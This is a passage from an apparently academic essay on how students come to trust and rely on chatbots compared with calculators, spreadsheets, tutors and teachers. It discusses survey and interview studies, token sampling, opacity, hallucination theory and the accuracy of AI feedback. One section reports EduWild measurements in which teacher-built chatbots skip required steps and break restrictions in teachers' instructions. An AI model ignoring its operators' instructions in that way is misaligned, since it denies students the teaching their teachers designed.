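The term is still useful, because being willing to rely on a chatbot is different from relying on it. But the definition does not justify everything that researchers measure as trust. In their 2025 questionnaire, Pitts and Motamedi asked students whether a chatbot would be sincere and act in their best interest. Ryan's objection applies to those beliefs, though not to the definition itself.

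### Trusting one source and asking another

In January 2026, Pal and colleagues published interviews in which students said they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. The researchers recruited eight participants through class forums and referrals and interviewed each for 60 to 75 minutes. Participants compared pairs of explanations about electrical engineering, one from a human source and one generated by AI. The researchers included wrong explanations based on common misconceptions, such as one in which the current in a photodiode was inversely proportional to the intensity of the light rather than directly proportional.

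Participants first judged the explanations without knowing their sources. They then saw labels saying "AI" or "human", which were accurate in one round and swapped in another. Each time, they chose an explanation, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and thought aloud. The paper doesn't report how often students chose each explanation or how confident they were, so readers can't tell how much the labels changed students' judgements. Its main finding is based on what students said about their habits.

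The students considered teaching assistants experienced and knowledgeable about the subject, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One who praised their knowledge added, "I don't want to bother them". Another knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to check its answers in private, without being judged. That student said, "I use it way more than I probably should". Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent and reliable a source seems, while reliance depends on how easy the source is to reach and how socially uncomfortable it is to ask.

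Low trust in AI here means lower trust than in a human expert. A student might think a teaching assistant would be right 95 percent of the time and a chatbot 85 percent, but still ask the chatbot tonight because seeing the assistant means waiting until Thursday and perhaps feeling foolish. If the student thought the chatbot was right only 40 percent of the time, they might not bother asking it. Trust still affects reliance in this example, although convenience decides which source the student uses. Pal and colleagues' suggestion that trust and reliance may operate independently is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

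Fear of judgement can also be a matter of trust. In Baier's terms, a student may trust a teaching assistant with a question about circuits but not with their reputation. The students would then be reluctant to ask because they have little trust in how the assistant will react, even if they have high trust in the assistant's knowledge.

Frequent use also differs from reliance. A student who asks a chatbot ten questions and checks every answer uses it a lot but relies very little on its answers alone. Pal and colleagues did not observe their participants' coursework, so they could not tell how often the students acted on the chatbot's answers.

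Eight interviews can show that some students willingly ask a source they trust less, and can suggest why. Finding out how common this is, or whether trust and reliance are unrelated across students, would require measuring both in a much larger group. Computer science graduates may also know more about AI errors than most students do. Even so, the interviews give teachers a reason to doubt that warnings about accuracy will be enough. A student who already expects mistakes but dreads office hours might benefit more from an anonymous way to ask a person, which is one of the researchers' suggestions.

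### Trust and the intention to use a chatbot

Pitts and Motamedi (2026) used a larger sample to examine what makes students intend to use chatbots. They started from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis introduced in 1989 to explain people's intention to use a technology by how useful and easy to use they think it is. They added trust, enjoyment and the perceived approval of other people. Each of the six scales had four statements, which 229 undergraduates rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

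The researchers then estimated the paths between the scales. A path coefficient gives the difference in one scale, in standard deviations, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in another when the other predictors in the equation stay the same. The direct path from trust to intention was 0.077 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.288). The indirect paths ran through usefulness and ease of use, and multiplying the published coefficients along each route shows how large each one was:

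| Route from trust to intention | Coefficients | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Through usefulness | 0.428 × 0.385 | 0.165 |
| Through ease of use | 0.354 × 0.142 | 0.050 |
| Through ease of use, then usefulness | 0.354 × 0.301 × 0.385 | 0.041 |
| All indirect routes | | 0.256 |
| Direct route | | 0.077 |

Trust's total indirect effect on intention to use chatbots was significant (p < 0.001) and made up about three quarters of its total effect of 0.333. The simple correlation between trust and intention was high, at 0.715. The model suggests that students who trust a chatbot intend to use it mainly because they also find it useful. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so students may instead have come to trust chatbots after finding them useful.

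Trust is also hard to separate from usefulness in the model. Pitts and Motamedi calculated a ratio that approaches 1 when two scales measure nearly the same thing. For trust and usefulness it was 0.904, just over the usual limit of 0.90. The overlap is understandable, since agreeing that one "could count on" a chatbot for assistance is close to agreeing that it would provide valuable support when needed. When two predictors overlap this much, a model cannot reliably estimate their separate effects, so the small direct path is weak evidence that trust has no influence of its own.

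The study is even weaker evidence that trust and reliance are distinct. One of the trust statements was "I could rely on an AI chatbot for assistance while I am learning", so the trust score partly measured willingness to rely. The outcome was intention to use a chatbot, which differs from reliance because a student can use one without following its advice. Pitts, Rani and Mildort address the issue more directly in *Trust And Reliance On AI In Education*, which relates students' trust to their reliance on an AI assistant during programming tasks.

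The acceptance study also complicates Pal and colleagues' division between trust and social influences. Students who thought people important to them would approve of chatbot use tended to trust chatbots more (path coefficient 0.580), while the direct path from approval to intention was small and not significant. Approval differs from fear of judgement, but in this study a social influence was closely connected with trust.

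The 229 students are almost certainly the same people as in Pitts and Motamedi's 2025 paper, so the two papers cannot count as independent confirmation of each other. Both report 293 responses cut to 229, a mean age of 20.27 and the same figures for chatbot use, and the average ratings of the statements they share match almost exactly. The 2025 paper dates the survey to autumn 2024 and reports ethical approval from the University of Florida, while the 2026 paper mentions only a large public research university.

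The two analyses also use the word "trust" for different things. The four statements that measure "trust" in 2026 are identical to those that measured "trusting intention" in 2025. The 2025 analysis used "trust" for beliefs about the chatbot, and one set of these, about whether it is functional, helpful and reliable, had a direct path to intention of 0.714. In the same group of students, trust therefore appears to predict intention directly either strongly or hardly at all, depending on which statements are labelled "trust" and which other predictors are in the model.

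## What trust in conventional software rests on

In Pitts and Motamedi's 2025 analysis, students who thought a chatbot was functional, helpful and reliable also tended to say they would use it. Researchers first identified those three beliefs for ordinary programs such as spreadsheets and databases. In *Trust in a specific technology* (2011), McKnight, Carter and colleagues set out to separate trust in a program from trust in the people behind it, such as an online seller. They objected to reusing the standard questions about trust in people, on the grounds that technologies "cannot 'care' about the trustor or have 'integrity' because they lack volition" (quoted in Pitts and Motamedi, 2025).

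### Three beliefs about a program

McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) argued in *Trust in Technology* that people can trust technology as well as other people. A pilot flying in poor visibility will say she trusts the radar, and she is in danger if it fails, even though it cannot fail on purpose. Trust between people is often about skill too. Someone choosing a brain surgeon assumes almost every surgeon will try to operate well, and wants to know whether this one can. If trust in the surgeon is mainly a belief about capability, people can hold the same kind of belief about a program.

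The surgeon example proves less than it seems to. The patient can ignore goodwill only because it is already there. But the argument is good enough for a study of what people believe about a program when they are willing to depend on it. Mayer and colleagues had given three grounds for trusting a person: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trustor good) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). McKnight and colleagues looked for the nearest equivalent that a program without a will could have:

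| Ground for trusting a person | Equivalent for a technology | Example with a spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality: it has the features the task needs | It has a function for the variance of a sample |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness: it provides adequate help when needed | A help page explains which variance function to use |
| Integrity | Reliability: it consistently works properly | The same five weights give the same variance tomorrow |

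*Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015) calls these beliefs system-like. Of the three, helpfulness is the least like its human counterpart, benevolence. In the questionnaire, helpfulness means little more than having a good help function. A benevolent friend might notice that a student has misunderstood the question, but a help page covers only the problems its writer foresaw.

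In the 2009 questionnaire, students on systems development courses rated statements about Oracle Developer, a tool for building database applications. The researchers measured students' willingness to depend on the tool by asking whether they felt they could do so for an important class assignment. One reliability statement was that the program "functions the same way each time I use it". A program that always gave the same wrong total would fit that statement, so the definition of reliability also requires the program to work properly.

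Some of the trust comes from outside the program. McKnight and colleagues use "structural assurance" to mean the belief that guarantees, contracts or technical support make success likely, regardless of the program, and "situational normality" to mean the comfort of being in a familiar kind of situation. For example, a student who has used one spreadsheet program for years will probably trust another before using it.

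### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which users base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it for that.

The student with the five parcels could have used a spreadsheet instead of a chatbot. Excel has two variance functions. VAR.S divides by one less than the number of values, and VAR.P divides by the number of values. A student who knows only that Excel has always calculated correctly (performance) might choose VAR.P and get 7.2. Excel's record would not help the student find the problem, because Excel would have made no mistake. Knowing what each function divides by (process) might help, as might knowing that Microsoft provides VAR.S for samples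 and VAR.P for whole populations (purpose).

Lee and See agree with McKnight and colleagues that automation has no intentions of its own, but they add that it embodies its designers' intentions. They therefore treat purpose as the counterpart of benevolence, whereas the three-belief account uses a help function. Purpose seems the better match. People rely on a sum function because somebody built it to add numbers, and they would still rely on it if it had no help page.

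Users also infer one kind of information from another. A run of correct totals suggests that the method is sound, and someone who understands the method can predict what it will do with new figures. Lee and See conclude that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. They also describe a study of workers adapting to new technology, whose trust rested first on trial and error, then on understanding, and finally on something like faith. Most students probably skip the understanding stage with calculators, since few could explain how a calculator finds a square root and they have little reason to learn.

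### Specifications and repeatable errors

Students can get by without that understanding because other people have it. Programmers work from a specification of what a function should return for a given input, so there is usually a definite answer to whether the program is wrong. Conventional software also normally gives the same output for the same input. A student who doubts a total can enter the figures again, or ask a classmate to, and any difference probably comes from a typing error.

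Repetition also makes faults in the program easier to find. In September 2007, users discovered that Excel 2007 displayed 77.1 times 850 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. Anyone with that version could confirm the error by typing the same two numbers, and Microsoft released a correction the following month. The correction also benefited students who had never heard of the fault. Much of people's trust in spreadsheets relies on other users in this way, and it is reasonable because so many of them use the same functions and would see the same errors.

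Finally, users know roughly what the program is for. They know, for example, that a calculator does arithmetic and can't judge whether an essay is convincing. Most people therefore use a program for tasks where its track record is relevant, though they may still choose the wrong function or press the wrong keys.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

Real calculators rarely get arithmetic wrong, but they still show a wrong answer when a user mistypes a digit or chooses the wrong operation. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested how closely students watch for such errors by programming an on-screen calculator to imitate them.

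In Study 1, 240 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette worked through six problems, believing they were helping test a tutoring program. For half of them, the calculator added 15 percent to two answers. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 minus 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 divided by 12. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the whole calculation at least twice, or saw the wrong answer and entered the right one. Of those who used the calculator, 20 of 94 showed suspicion on the subtraction and 8 of 109 on the division. When invited to comment on the experience at the end, 4 of the 120 students reported being suspicious.

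That last figure probably understates what students noticed, because the page did not ask about the calculator and some may have blamed their own typing. The other counts leave out students who felt uneasy but entered 60 anyway, and those who did the problem without the on-screen calculator and so never saw its answer. Retyping did indicate suspicion, however, since among students whose calculator worked properly, fewer than 2 percent retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division.

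For Study 2, the researchers moved to Texas Tech University, recruited 120 students and raised the added error to 120 percent, because smaller increases had made little difference in pilot tests. The displayed answer to the subtraction problem was now 114. They also added two problems whose displayed answers broke a basic rule. The product of −9 and −7 appeared as a negative number, and 0.5 times 0.9 appeared as 3.45, although multiplying two numbers between zero and one always gives a result below one. Study 3 repeated this with 122 students and offered $5 gift cards to 12 of the top-scoring 15 percent.

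| Calculator users who showed suspicion | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | not included | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | not included | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| All students who reported suspicion at the end | 4 of 120 (3%) | 47 of 120 (39%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

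The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts. For the first two problems in Study 3, the paper gives 52.21 and 38.30 percent, which do not match those counts.

Students who were better with numbers were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies. The researchers measured numeracy with 28 questions on topics such as risk, fractions and probability. In Study 1, each extra correct answer was associated with roughly 22 percent higher odds of suspicion. Prior knowledge similarly protected learners in the chatbot study by Li and colleagues. Numeracy did not affect whether students used the calculator, so the more numerate ones seem to have used it just as often but monitored it more closely.

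The wording of the problems also mattered, but only when the errors were large. Half the students saw the subtraction and the division as bare numbers, and the other half saw them as questions about a grandmother's age and a student's tuition fees. In Study 1 the wording had no detectable effect, and neither did a four-second delay before the answer appeared. In Study 2, the concrete wording multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that the larger error significantly raised suspicion only in combination with the concrete wording. Much of the jump from 21 to 61 percent on the subtraction therefore came from students who were told that a grandmother was 114 and could catch the mistake by knowing how long people live, without doing any arithmetic.

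The gift cards did not significantly increase suspicion, which rose on two problems and fell on the other two compared with Study 2. Students in Study 3 averaged 16.6 on the numeracy questions, against 14.4 in the earlier studies, and the researchers took this as a sign that the incentive worked. But each study recruited its own students, so the third group may have been better at mathematics. A small chance of five dollars is also a much smaller incentive than a grade, so the result is weak evidence that students would be equally trusting in an exam.

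Another question in Studies 2 and 3 involved no false answer. It asked students to simplify −5.25², which is negative because, by convention, the square applies only to 5.25. In Study 2, only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most squared 5.25 correctly but left off the minus sign. Excel would not have helped them, because it applies the minus sign before the power, as Microsoft documents, and returns a positive number for −5.25^2. Excel meets its specification and gives the same answer every time, but a student who copies that answer into an algebra assignment is still wrong.

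In Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019), LaCour suggests that people mistake what technology lets them do for their own ability. That may be true, but the experiments did not ask students how good they thought they were at arithmetic.

Trust in a calculator's arithmetic is well founded, since real calculators almost never get it wrong. It is less clear whether students' trust would respond to a change in the calculator, which is the test Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust. In this study, the researchers made the calculator give some wrong answers. In seven of the ten results for individual problems, most users showed no suspicion, and those who did become suspicious went on using the calculator about as much as before. The test is a little unfair, because students saw only two or four wrong answers after years of right ones. Even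 so, when a dependable calculator gives an odd result, it makes sense to suspect a typing mistake and enter the problem again, and on most of the problems most students didn't do that. They extended a justified trust in the calculator to the number on the screen, which also depends on what they typed and whether they chose the right operation.

### Hints and writing feedback

Teaching software gives advice, which is harder to check than a sum. An intelligent tutoring system sets problems, follows the student's steps and offers hints. Aleven, Stahl and Schworm (2003) reviewed research on such help in *Help seeking and help design in interactive learning environments*. They reported that students who used help effectively learned more, but that many did not use it effectively. Maniktala et al. (2020) describe some students abusing hints to finish sooner and others avoiding help they need.

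Clicking through hints or avoiding them is weak evidence of whether a student trusts them. One student may click through hints without caring whether they are good, while another may think they are excellent but want to solve the problem alone. Many programming students never ask for a hint, partly because they want to work independently.

Price, Zhi and Barnes, in *Hint Generation Under Uncertainty*, studied how the quality of hints affects students' willingness to seek and use them while programming. Students who receive poor hints become less likely to ask for more, even when they are struggling. This is what one would expect of trust based on performance alone, because a beginner who cannot see how the system produced a bad hint cannot tell whether the next will be better.

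*Help Helps, but only so Much*, by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, describes the Help Tutor, a program that commented on students' use of hints as they worked. In a classroom study, its feedback led students to use hints more deliberately.

In *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, Ranalli (2021) recorded the screens of six Mandarin-speaking university students as they went through feedback from the writing checker Grammarly on their own English coursework. He then interviewed them about why they had accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. Earlier studies had attributed better use of such feedback to higher English proficiency, but in this group it depended on trust in the feedback. The students mostly treated the exercise as proofreading rather than a chance to learn, perhaps because Grammarly usually supplied the correction and left them little to work out. Six students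 are too few to settle whether trust generally matters more than proficiency. Grammarly also used machine learning by then, so it was not purely conventional software.

Zohali et al. followed 38 learners of English for ten weeks and compared how they responded to feedback from teachers and from Criterion, an automated writing program. The learners engaged about equally with language corrections from either source. They engaged more with comments on the text as a whole when a teacher had written them, which the researchers attributed to greater trust in teachers. Such comments are also harder for a learner to check than a corrected verb ending.

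## What opaque models and probabilistic outputs change

Pitts and Motamedi contrast chatbots, whose replies students find hard to anticipate or verify, with educational technologies that have "predictable, rule-based functions", although learners could not fully check the comments they got from Criterion or Grammarly either. They note that a chatbot's output is probabilistic, so the same question can get different answers, and that its model is opaque, so a student can't find out how it reached any of them. A program can have one of these properties without the other, since it could draw its answers at random by a method anyone can read, or be unreadable and still give the same answer every time.

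### How a model draws its next token

A language model calculates a score for every token that might come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities:

p(i) = e^(s(i)/T) / (e^(s(1)/T) + e^(s(2)/T) + … + e^(s(n)/T))

Here s(i) is the score of token i, n is the number of possible tokens, e is about 2.718, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens.

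Suppose a student asks whether to divide by five, and only three tokens could begin the reply: "No", "Not" (as in "Not quite") and "Yes". Their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the middle column below. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, which makes the most likely token even more likely.

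| First token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "Not" | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At a temperature of 1, each reply has a 0.665 probability of beginning with "No". If ten students ask the question, the chance that at least one gets a different first token is therefore 1 − 0.665^10, or 98 percent. Much of this variation is harmless, since "Not quite" and "No" lead to the same verdict. But the chance that at least one student gets a wrong "Yes" is 61 percent at a temperature of 1 and 15 percent at 0.5.

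These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how often real chatbots get variance wrong. A real model draws each token of its reply from many thousands of possible tokens. Many models also work through the problem before the visible reply begins, and by then one verdict may have nearly all the probability.

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score. Even then, replies can differ slightly. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compared two models at this setting and found that a version of Llama gave perfectly consistent scores, but GPT-4 did not. Students using an ordinary chatbot usually can't see or change the temperature. On Playlab, the platform where educators built the chatbots in *EduWild*, the educator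 chooses it as part of the chatbot's configuration.

### Variation and error

Sampling explains why two students get different replies, but a wrong reply may have another cause. Suppose the model had learned poorly and scored "Yes" at 2 and "No" at 0, when the right answer was "No". At a temperature of zero, all ten students would get the same wrong answer. At a temperature of 1, about a third of the replies would begin with "Not" or "No", and students who compared notes might notice the disagreement. Lowering the temperature makes the model's most likely answer more common, whether or not it is right.

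In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 graded fifteen handwritten computer graphics exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.96, but the first run averaged 1.18 marks out of 20 more than the human grader, and the second averaged 0.18 more than the first. A student who asked for a second run would probably have got a similar total with a similar bias.

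*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores from eleven models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The temperature setting accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeat runs, depending on the model, but changed each model's harshness by no more than 9 points in 1,000. Averaging more runs doesn't remove a bias that the runs share. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), four models' scores matched their own repeat runs much more closely than they matched human raters' scores, and combining seven runs was no more accurate than using one.

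GPT-4's feedback in the Munich trial showed both harmless variation and repeated error. Herklotz and colleagues compared the feedback it gave to students who had answered the same multiple-choice question correctly. One student was told only that the chosen options were measures of central tendency. Another was also told why the remaining option was not one, and a third got an explanation of the concepts as well. All three pieces of feedback were correct, but the researchers point out that the third student had a better chance to learn something.

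The errors, by contrast, often repeated. Two mistakes on two questions accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback. In almost half of its feedback on one question, GPT-4 took the quartiles from an earlier table instead of the new one. On the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children. Random variation alone would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Students could have caught the quartile mistake by comparing their feedback, much as users caught Excel's error in 2007, but each student saw only their own.

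Variation can be useful because it exposes a guess. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of the doctoral thesis by Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at the company. It gave three different answers, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable knowledge to draw on. A student can test for this by asking an important question twice in separate conversations. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because answers can match by chance. In the example where "Yes" scores 2, two replies would both begin with "Yes" 44 percent of the time.

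Students may not draw that distinction. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, 31 graduate students answered verbal reasoning questions with help from a simulated chatbot. The researchers varied the style of its replies between questions, making some standard, some lengthy, some unstructured and some ambiguous. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.617) and more harm to their learning (0.499). Neither reported effect correlated with how many questions they got right.

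The researchers worry that students will abandon tools that help them, but the evidence for this is thin. With 31 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link with accuracy. It also tested changes of style, so it can't show how students react when a chatbot gives two different verdicts on the same step. Contradictory verdicts would be a sensible reason to lose trust, unlike a change of layout. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers.

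### What hides a model's workings

In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity in machine learning: companies keep their systems secret, users lack the training to understand them, and the models are so large and complex that even a trained person with full access can't follow them. Disclosure would help with secrecy and teaching would help with lack of training, but neither would make a model with billions of parameters understandable.

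Some of the opacity comes from secrecy, which companies could choose to end. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report that developers name broad categories of training data but withhold the details. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledged using licensed sources but did not publish the composition of its dataset. Carson and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits, including over copyright, is one reason. They add that training doesn't preserve a link between what a model learned and its sources. Even if OpenAI published every document, a student could not trace the sentence "divide by five" back to a bad lecture note.

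Lack of training matters less to the student with the parcels than it may seem. A neural networks course would explain why chatbots make mistakes in general, but it would not show whether this reply is wrong. A statistics course would be more useful.

The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argued in 2021 that opacity is an obstacle to trust because trust requires transparency. Almost no one can see how deep neural networks reach their conclusions, so it remains an open question how far anyone can trust them. Von Eschenbach thought it more promising to build trust in the wider system of people and institutions around the AI.

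Von Eschenbach's argument fails as a description of students, since many of them do trust chatbots. It is more plausible as a claim about when trust is justified, but it is still too demanding. A patient can have good reason to trust a surgeon without following the surgeon's reasoning. A student who could follow every step of a chatbot's reasoning would have little uncertainty left, and so little need to trust it. The argument makes trust depend on what Lee and See call process, whereas Lee and See also allow trust to rest on performance. It would be easier to defend the weaker premise that somebody competent has to be able to check the system, even if the student can't.

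Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not provide that check, because the explanation is also text generated token by token. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that it may not match the process that produced the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. A student can still learn from an explanation of variance and test it against a textbook, but that gives them evidence about the statistics, not about the model.

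### Spreadsheets and teachers are opaque too

Spreadsheets and teachers are also opaque to students. Microsoft keeps Excel's source code secret, and most students could not follow it if they had it. Of Burrell's three causes of opacity, only scale clearly separates a chatbot from a spreadsheet, because a programmer at Microsoft can read the variance function line by line. Nobody can read a teacher's brain that way, so opacity alone can't explain why a chatbot would deserve less trust than a teacher.

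Teachers' feedback varies too, so variation does not set chatbots apart from them. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared written feedback from nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's model o1 on 90 student answers about short pieces of code. Three researchers rated the feedback on criteria such as whether it identified a flaw and gave useful guidance. One teaching assistant often wrote the best feedback, but o1 did better on average, so in this study a human was the riskier source for a student who can't choose their teaching assistant.

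One can still argue that chatbots differ from conventional software because nobody has specified what they should output, their errors are hard to predict, and their fluent wording does not signal those errors. Some of these points are more convincing than others.

### Instructions in place of a specification

The definition of Excel's variance function determines whether its output is right. There is no comparable specification for how a chatbot should respond to a student who has divided by five when calculating the variance of a sample of five values. This matters little when the chatbot is giving information, because the statistics still have a right answer. It matters more for feedback and guidance, where a good reply depends on what the teacher wants. One teacher might want the chatbot to give the rule for what to divide by, and another might want it to ask the student what the sample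 is for.

Teachers can supply part of a specification by writing instructions, and *EduWild* shows how well chatbots keep to them. Educators on a professional development programme built the chatbots for their own courses or colleagues. The researchers collected 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and the people they were meant for, mostly students, from February 2025 to July 2026. They then used another language model to look for 29 kinds of failure, after checking its labels against their own on 45 conversations. The six most common were:

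| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipping a required step | 53.8% |
| Not explaining the chatbot's role and scope | 33.4% |
| Giving too much information for the learner or task | 27.1% |
| Asking several questions at once | 21.1% |
| Breaking a restriction in the teacher's instructions | 16.6% |
| Giving incorrect content | 10.1% |

Chatbots skipped a required step in more than five times as many conversations as those in which they gave incorrect content. A student could check every fact and still miss the skipped step, because the facts could all be right. Suppose a teacher tells the chatbot to ask for the student's own attempt before giving any formula. If it gives the correct formula straight away, a student who doesn't know about the instruction sees only a quick and helpful answer. When chatbots don't explain their role, students also lack what Lee and See call purpose,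 information about what a tool is for.

The figures describe these 35 chatbots better than chatbots in general. The five busiest accounted for 56 percent of the conversations. Chatbots gave away an answer too early in 8.6 percent of conversations, or about 77, but roughly 60 of those came from a single chatbot. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models when the researchers exported the data, but some conversations took place more than a year earlier, possibly with older models, so the 10.1 percent figure does not measure any current model's accuracy.

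The researchers also tried to make the chatbots follow instructions more reliably. They gave ten of them extra instructions, one set for each failure in the table, and recruited 200 American college students to act as the intended users. Half talked to the original chatbots and half to the modified ones. Incorrect content fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percent of conversations, but skipped steps fell only from 43.9 to 32.2 percent. Answers given too early rose from 6.0 to 9.8 percent. The researchers think the instructions against excessive questions and support led the chatbots to answer sooner, but with 100 conversations on each side the rise could also be chance.

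A programmer who corrects Excel's variance function can expect its other functions to stay the same. An instruction to a chatbot can affect everything the model generates afterward, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. Chatbots therefore differ from conventional software in lacking a specification. They differ less from teachers, who also work without one and sometimes depart from their lesson plans, although teachers can usually explain what they had planned.

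### How often AI feedback is wrong

If students knew where a chatbot's errors were likely to fall, they could trust it elsewhere. The most recent detailed figures come from AlGhamdi's study, which used a midterm exam at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia in April 2026. Students wrote by hand in Arabic and English. Claude Opus 4.6 had the answer key and marking rules, and commented on each answer. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, checked 400 comments on 20 papers and judged 380 of them accurate, 13 partly accurate and 7 inaccurate. The paper's percentages give these counts by type of question:

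| Type of question | Accurate comments on answers that lost marks | Accurate comments on answers with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33 of 36 | 64 of 64 |
| Short written answer | 54 of 58 | 22 of 22 |
| Drawing | 3 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
| Analysis | 67 of 68 | 52 of 52 |
| Evaluation of an argument | 48 of 48 | 32 of 32 |

Twelve of the 20 faulty comments concerned a single question, which asked students to draw what three graphics commands would display. On the other questions, 8 of 380 comments were faulty, or about 2 percent, and all 8 were on answers that had lost marks. As with GPT-4 in Munich, these errors affected the students who most needed correction. However, eight is a small number, and only one person judged the comments.

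Accurate comments can also come with generous marks. On these 20 papers, each marked out of 20, Claude gave an average of 0.68 marks more than AlGhamdi did. On two questions about refresh rates and frame rates, it tended to award marks for correct definitions that didn't address the misleading advice in the question. Its marks matched AlGhamdi's on only 55 percent of answers to one question and 60 percent to the other, even though nearly all its comments on the analysis questions were accurate. When Claude misses an error and gives an undeserved mark, the student has no reason to complain.

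The figures also depend on the model. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) tested whether tutoring replies contained factual errors, such as a number copied wrongly from the problem. GPT-5 scored 96 percent and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano 38 percent. When the student was wrong, GPT-4.1-nano scored 16 percent, while GPT-5 scored slightly higher than when the student was right. GPT-5 also served as a judge and may have favoured its own replies. Even so, the gap is wide enough to matter to a student whose school offers a chatbot under the school's name without saying which model it uses.

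Conventional software can easily catch some AI errors. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), an AI wrote test cases to expose faults in students' programs. A good test fails the student's program but passes the teacher's correct solution. But 24 percent of the tests failed both, so they could send a student looking for a fault that the program didn't have. A teacher could remove all of these automatically by first running each test on the correct solution. There is no such automatic check for a written explanation, such as a paragraph about variance.

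Researchers can therefore predict a good deal about AI errors, enough to advise teachers to distrust comments on drawings and avoid the smallest models. But a student who receives one comment on a short written answer can conclude from these figures only that the comment is probably right, which may be enough for an ungraded exercise. A spreadsheet function's track record is much more informative because it covers the same calculation the student is about to make. Chatbots and conventional software therefore differ here only in degree, and the difference shrinks with a better model.

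### Why models state falsehoods confidently

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true.

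Kalai and colleagues link writing true statements to the apparently easier task of recognising them. Their proof uses a test that mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. Any language model can be used to classify these statements by counting a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is, roughly, at least twice its error rate on this test. The exact result subtracts two corrections, which are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

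If a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no basis for picking the right date over the 364 wrong ones. It still tends to give a date, because in the text it learned from, "was born on" is normally followed by one. An analysis of a simplified setting shows that the share of false answers will be at least about as large as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20 percent of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the training data.

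This suggests that how far a student can trust a model's answer depends more on the kind of fact than on how hard it seems. Thousands of textbooks give the rule about dividing by one less than the number of observations, so a model has had many chances to learn it. The page on which a little-known article defines a term may appear once in the training data or not at all. A student should be more suspicious of the page number than of the rule, although the model states both with equal confidence. The theorem gives no comparable assurance that a model will apply the rule correctly to a student's own work, where it can go wrong for other reasons.

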